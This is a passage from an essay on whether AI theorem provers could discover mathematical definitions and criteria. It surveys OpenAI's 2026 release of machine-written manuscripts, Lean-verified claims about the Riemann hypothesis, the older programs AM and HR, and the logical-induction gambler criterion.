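That release, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant in 372 groups, roughly one for every eleven problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's paid service for hard questions. Nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased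 frontier AI model*.

No single body has checked the whole collection. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the manuscripts, but the group has not endorsed the findings. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some serious errors among the proofs without a Lean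 version.

A Lean proof removes doubts about the reasoning, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point in August about ten earlier results from OpenAI, and added that a mathematician must also judge whether each result matters. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

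The same article reports that in late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Outsiders cannot check this claim because a committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until the committee is convinced it is correct.

The best-checked of the famous results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean and credited much of it to the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within about a day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library had certified both the statement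 and the proof, using several independent checkers.

These results make it much more plausible that a prover could have completed the combination task. The task was precisely stated, specialists had failed at it for only a few months, and its solution turned out to be short. AI systems have now solved some problems that had been open for decades. But most of the evidence is selected successes. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

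The way these machines work is also evidence that a prover could have found the criterion. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers, of 2016 and 2019, and attributes the success to extraordinary patience in fitting known pieces together. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of science wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had instead found solutions in papers that Bloom did not know about, which was still an impressive literature search. Most of the ideas in logical induction were in print by 2016, so someone able to search the literature tirelessly might have combined them sooner.

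A direct experiment would be hard to interpret, because any current model given the problem of October 2015 was probably trained on *Logical Induction*. Epoch AI can rule out this kind of contamination for its benchmark, because nobody had solved the conjectures before the models' training data ended. A similar test for logical induction would require a strong model trained only on text from before 2016.

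### Problems and definitions from machines

There is less evidence that machines can form worthwhile definitions, and it is older. In 1976 Douglas Lenat described AM, a program that started from about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and built new ones using rules of thumb about what is interesting. It arrived at whole numbers, primes and a version of Goldbach's conjecture. But Lenat watched the program and picked out the concepts that mattered. In 1984 Ritchie and Hanna also questioned whether the program's published description matched what it did.

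In the late 1990s, a program called HR, by Simon Colton and colleagues, defined the whole numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton called them refactorable numbers and proved theorems about them, then learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. A program can generate many definitions like this, but it is difficult to tell which ones are worth studying.

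People also made that judgement in a more recent case. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind and several universities trained a network to predict one property of a knot from others. The network showed which of those properties mattered, and the mathematicians on the team used them to define a new quantity, the natural slope, and prove a theorem about it.

According to Infobae, several mathematicians suggested that OpenAI's model had itself posed some of the problems in the company's October release. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these problems, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can state new conjectures in existing terms. That goes beyond the definition of a prover, but it is less than inventing the terms.

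Surveys of how mathematicians use AI don't yet help answer this question. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of the preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged some use of AI and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution, but neither figure separates definitions from proofs. In a magazine profile that Willison (2026) quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao expects people to keep the creative parts of large projects while machines do most of the technical work. That forecast of how people will divide the work doesn't establish that machines couldn't do the creative parts.

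Alpöge's account of the work on the Riemann hypothesis is more informative, although it is one participant's view. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a replacement, a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and, near the end, "far outpaced me", he says in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. By this account, Alpöge supplied the plan and Claude supplied steps that he does not yet fully understand. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, considers the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built. She sees building and understanding such structures as the purpose of mathematics, according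 to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays her comments from the Financial Times.

Still, a proof of 17 million lines almost certainly contains a great many definitions that no person wrote. Mathematicians routinely introduce auxiliary definitions to prove a known statement, and provers do the same. The clear test of such a definition is whether the proof succeeds.

The gambler began as an auxiliary definition of this kind, introduced to meet two exact requirements. A machine working on the same problem could have introduced gamblers for the same reason, and this is the best argument against the premise that the formal requirements of early 2016 were not enough. The requirements did not imply the criterion, since an algorithm can satisfy both and still contradict itself about κₙ. But a strong prover trying to meet them might have found a proof that contained the criterion.

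Somebody would then have had to find the criterion in the prover's proof. Alpöge says a machine-generated draft of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he has yet to master the parts that Claude worked out. In a proof like that, the condition that no efficient gambler can win without limit might appear as one lemma among thousands. The condition is valuable because it implies properties beyond the original problem, such as self-trust and good conditional probabilities, and a prover asked only for an algorithm would have had no reason to look for those.
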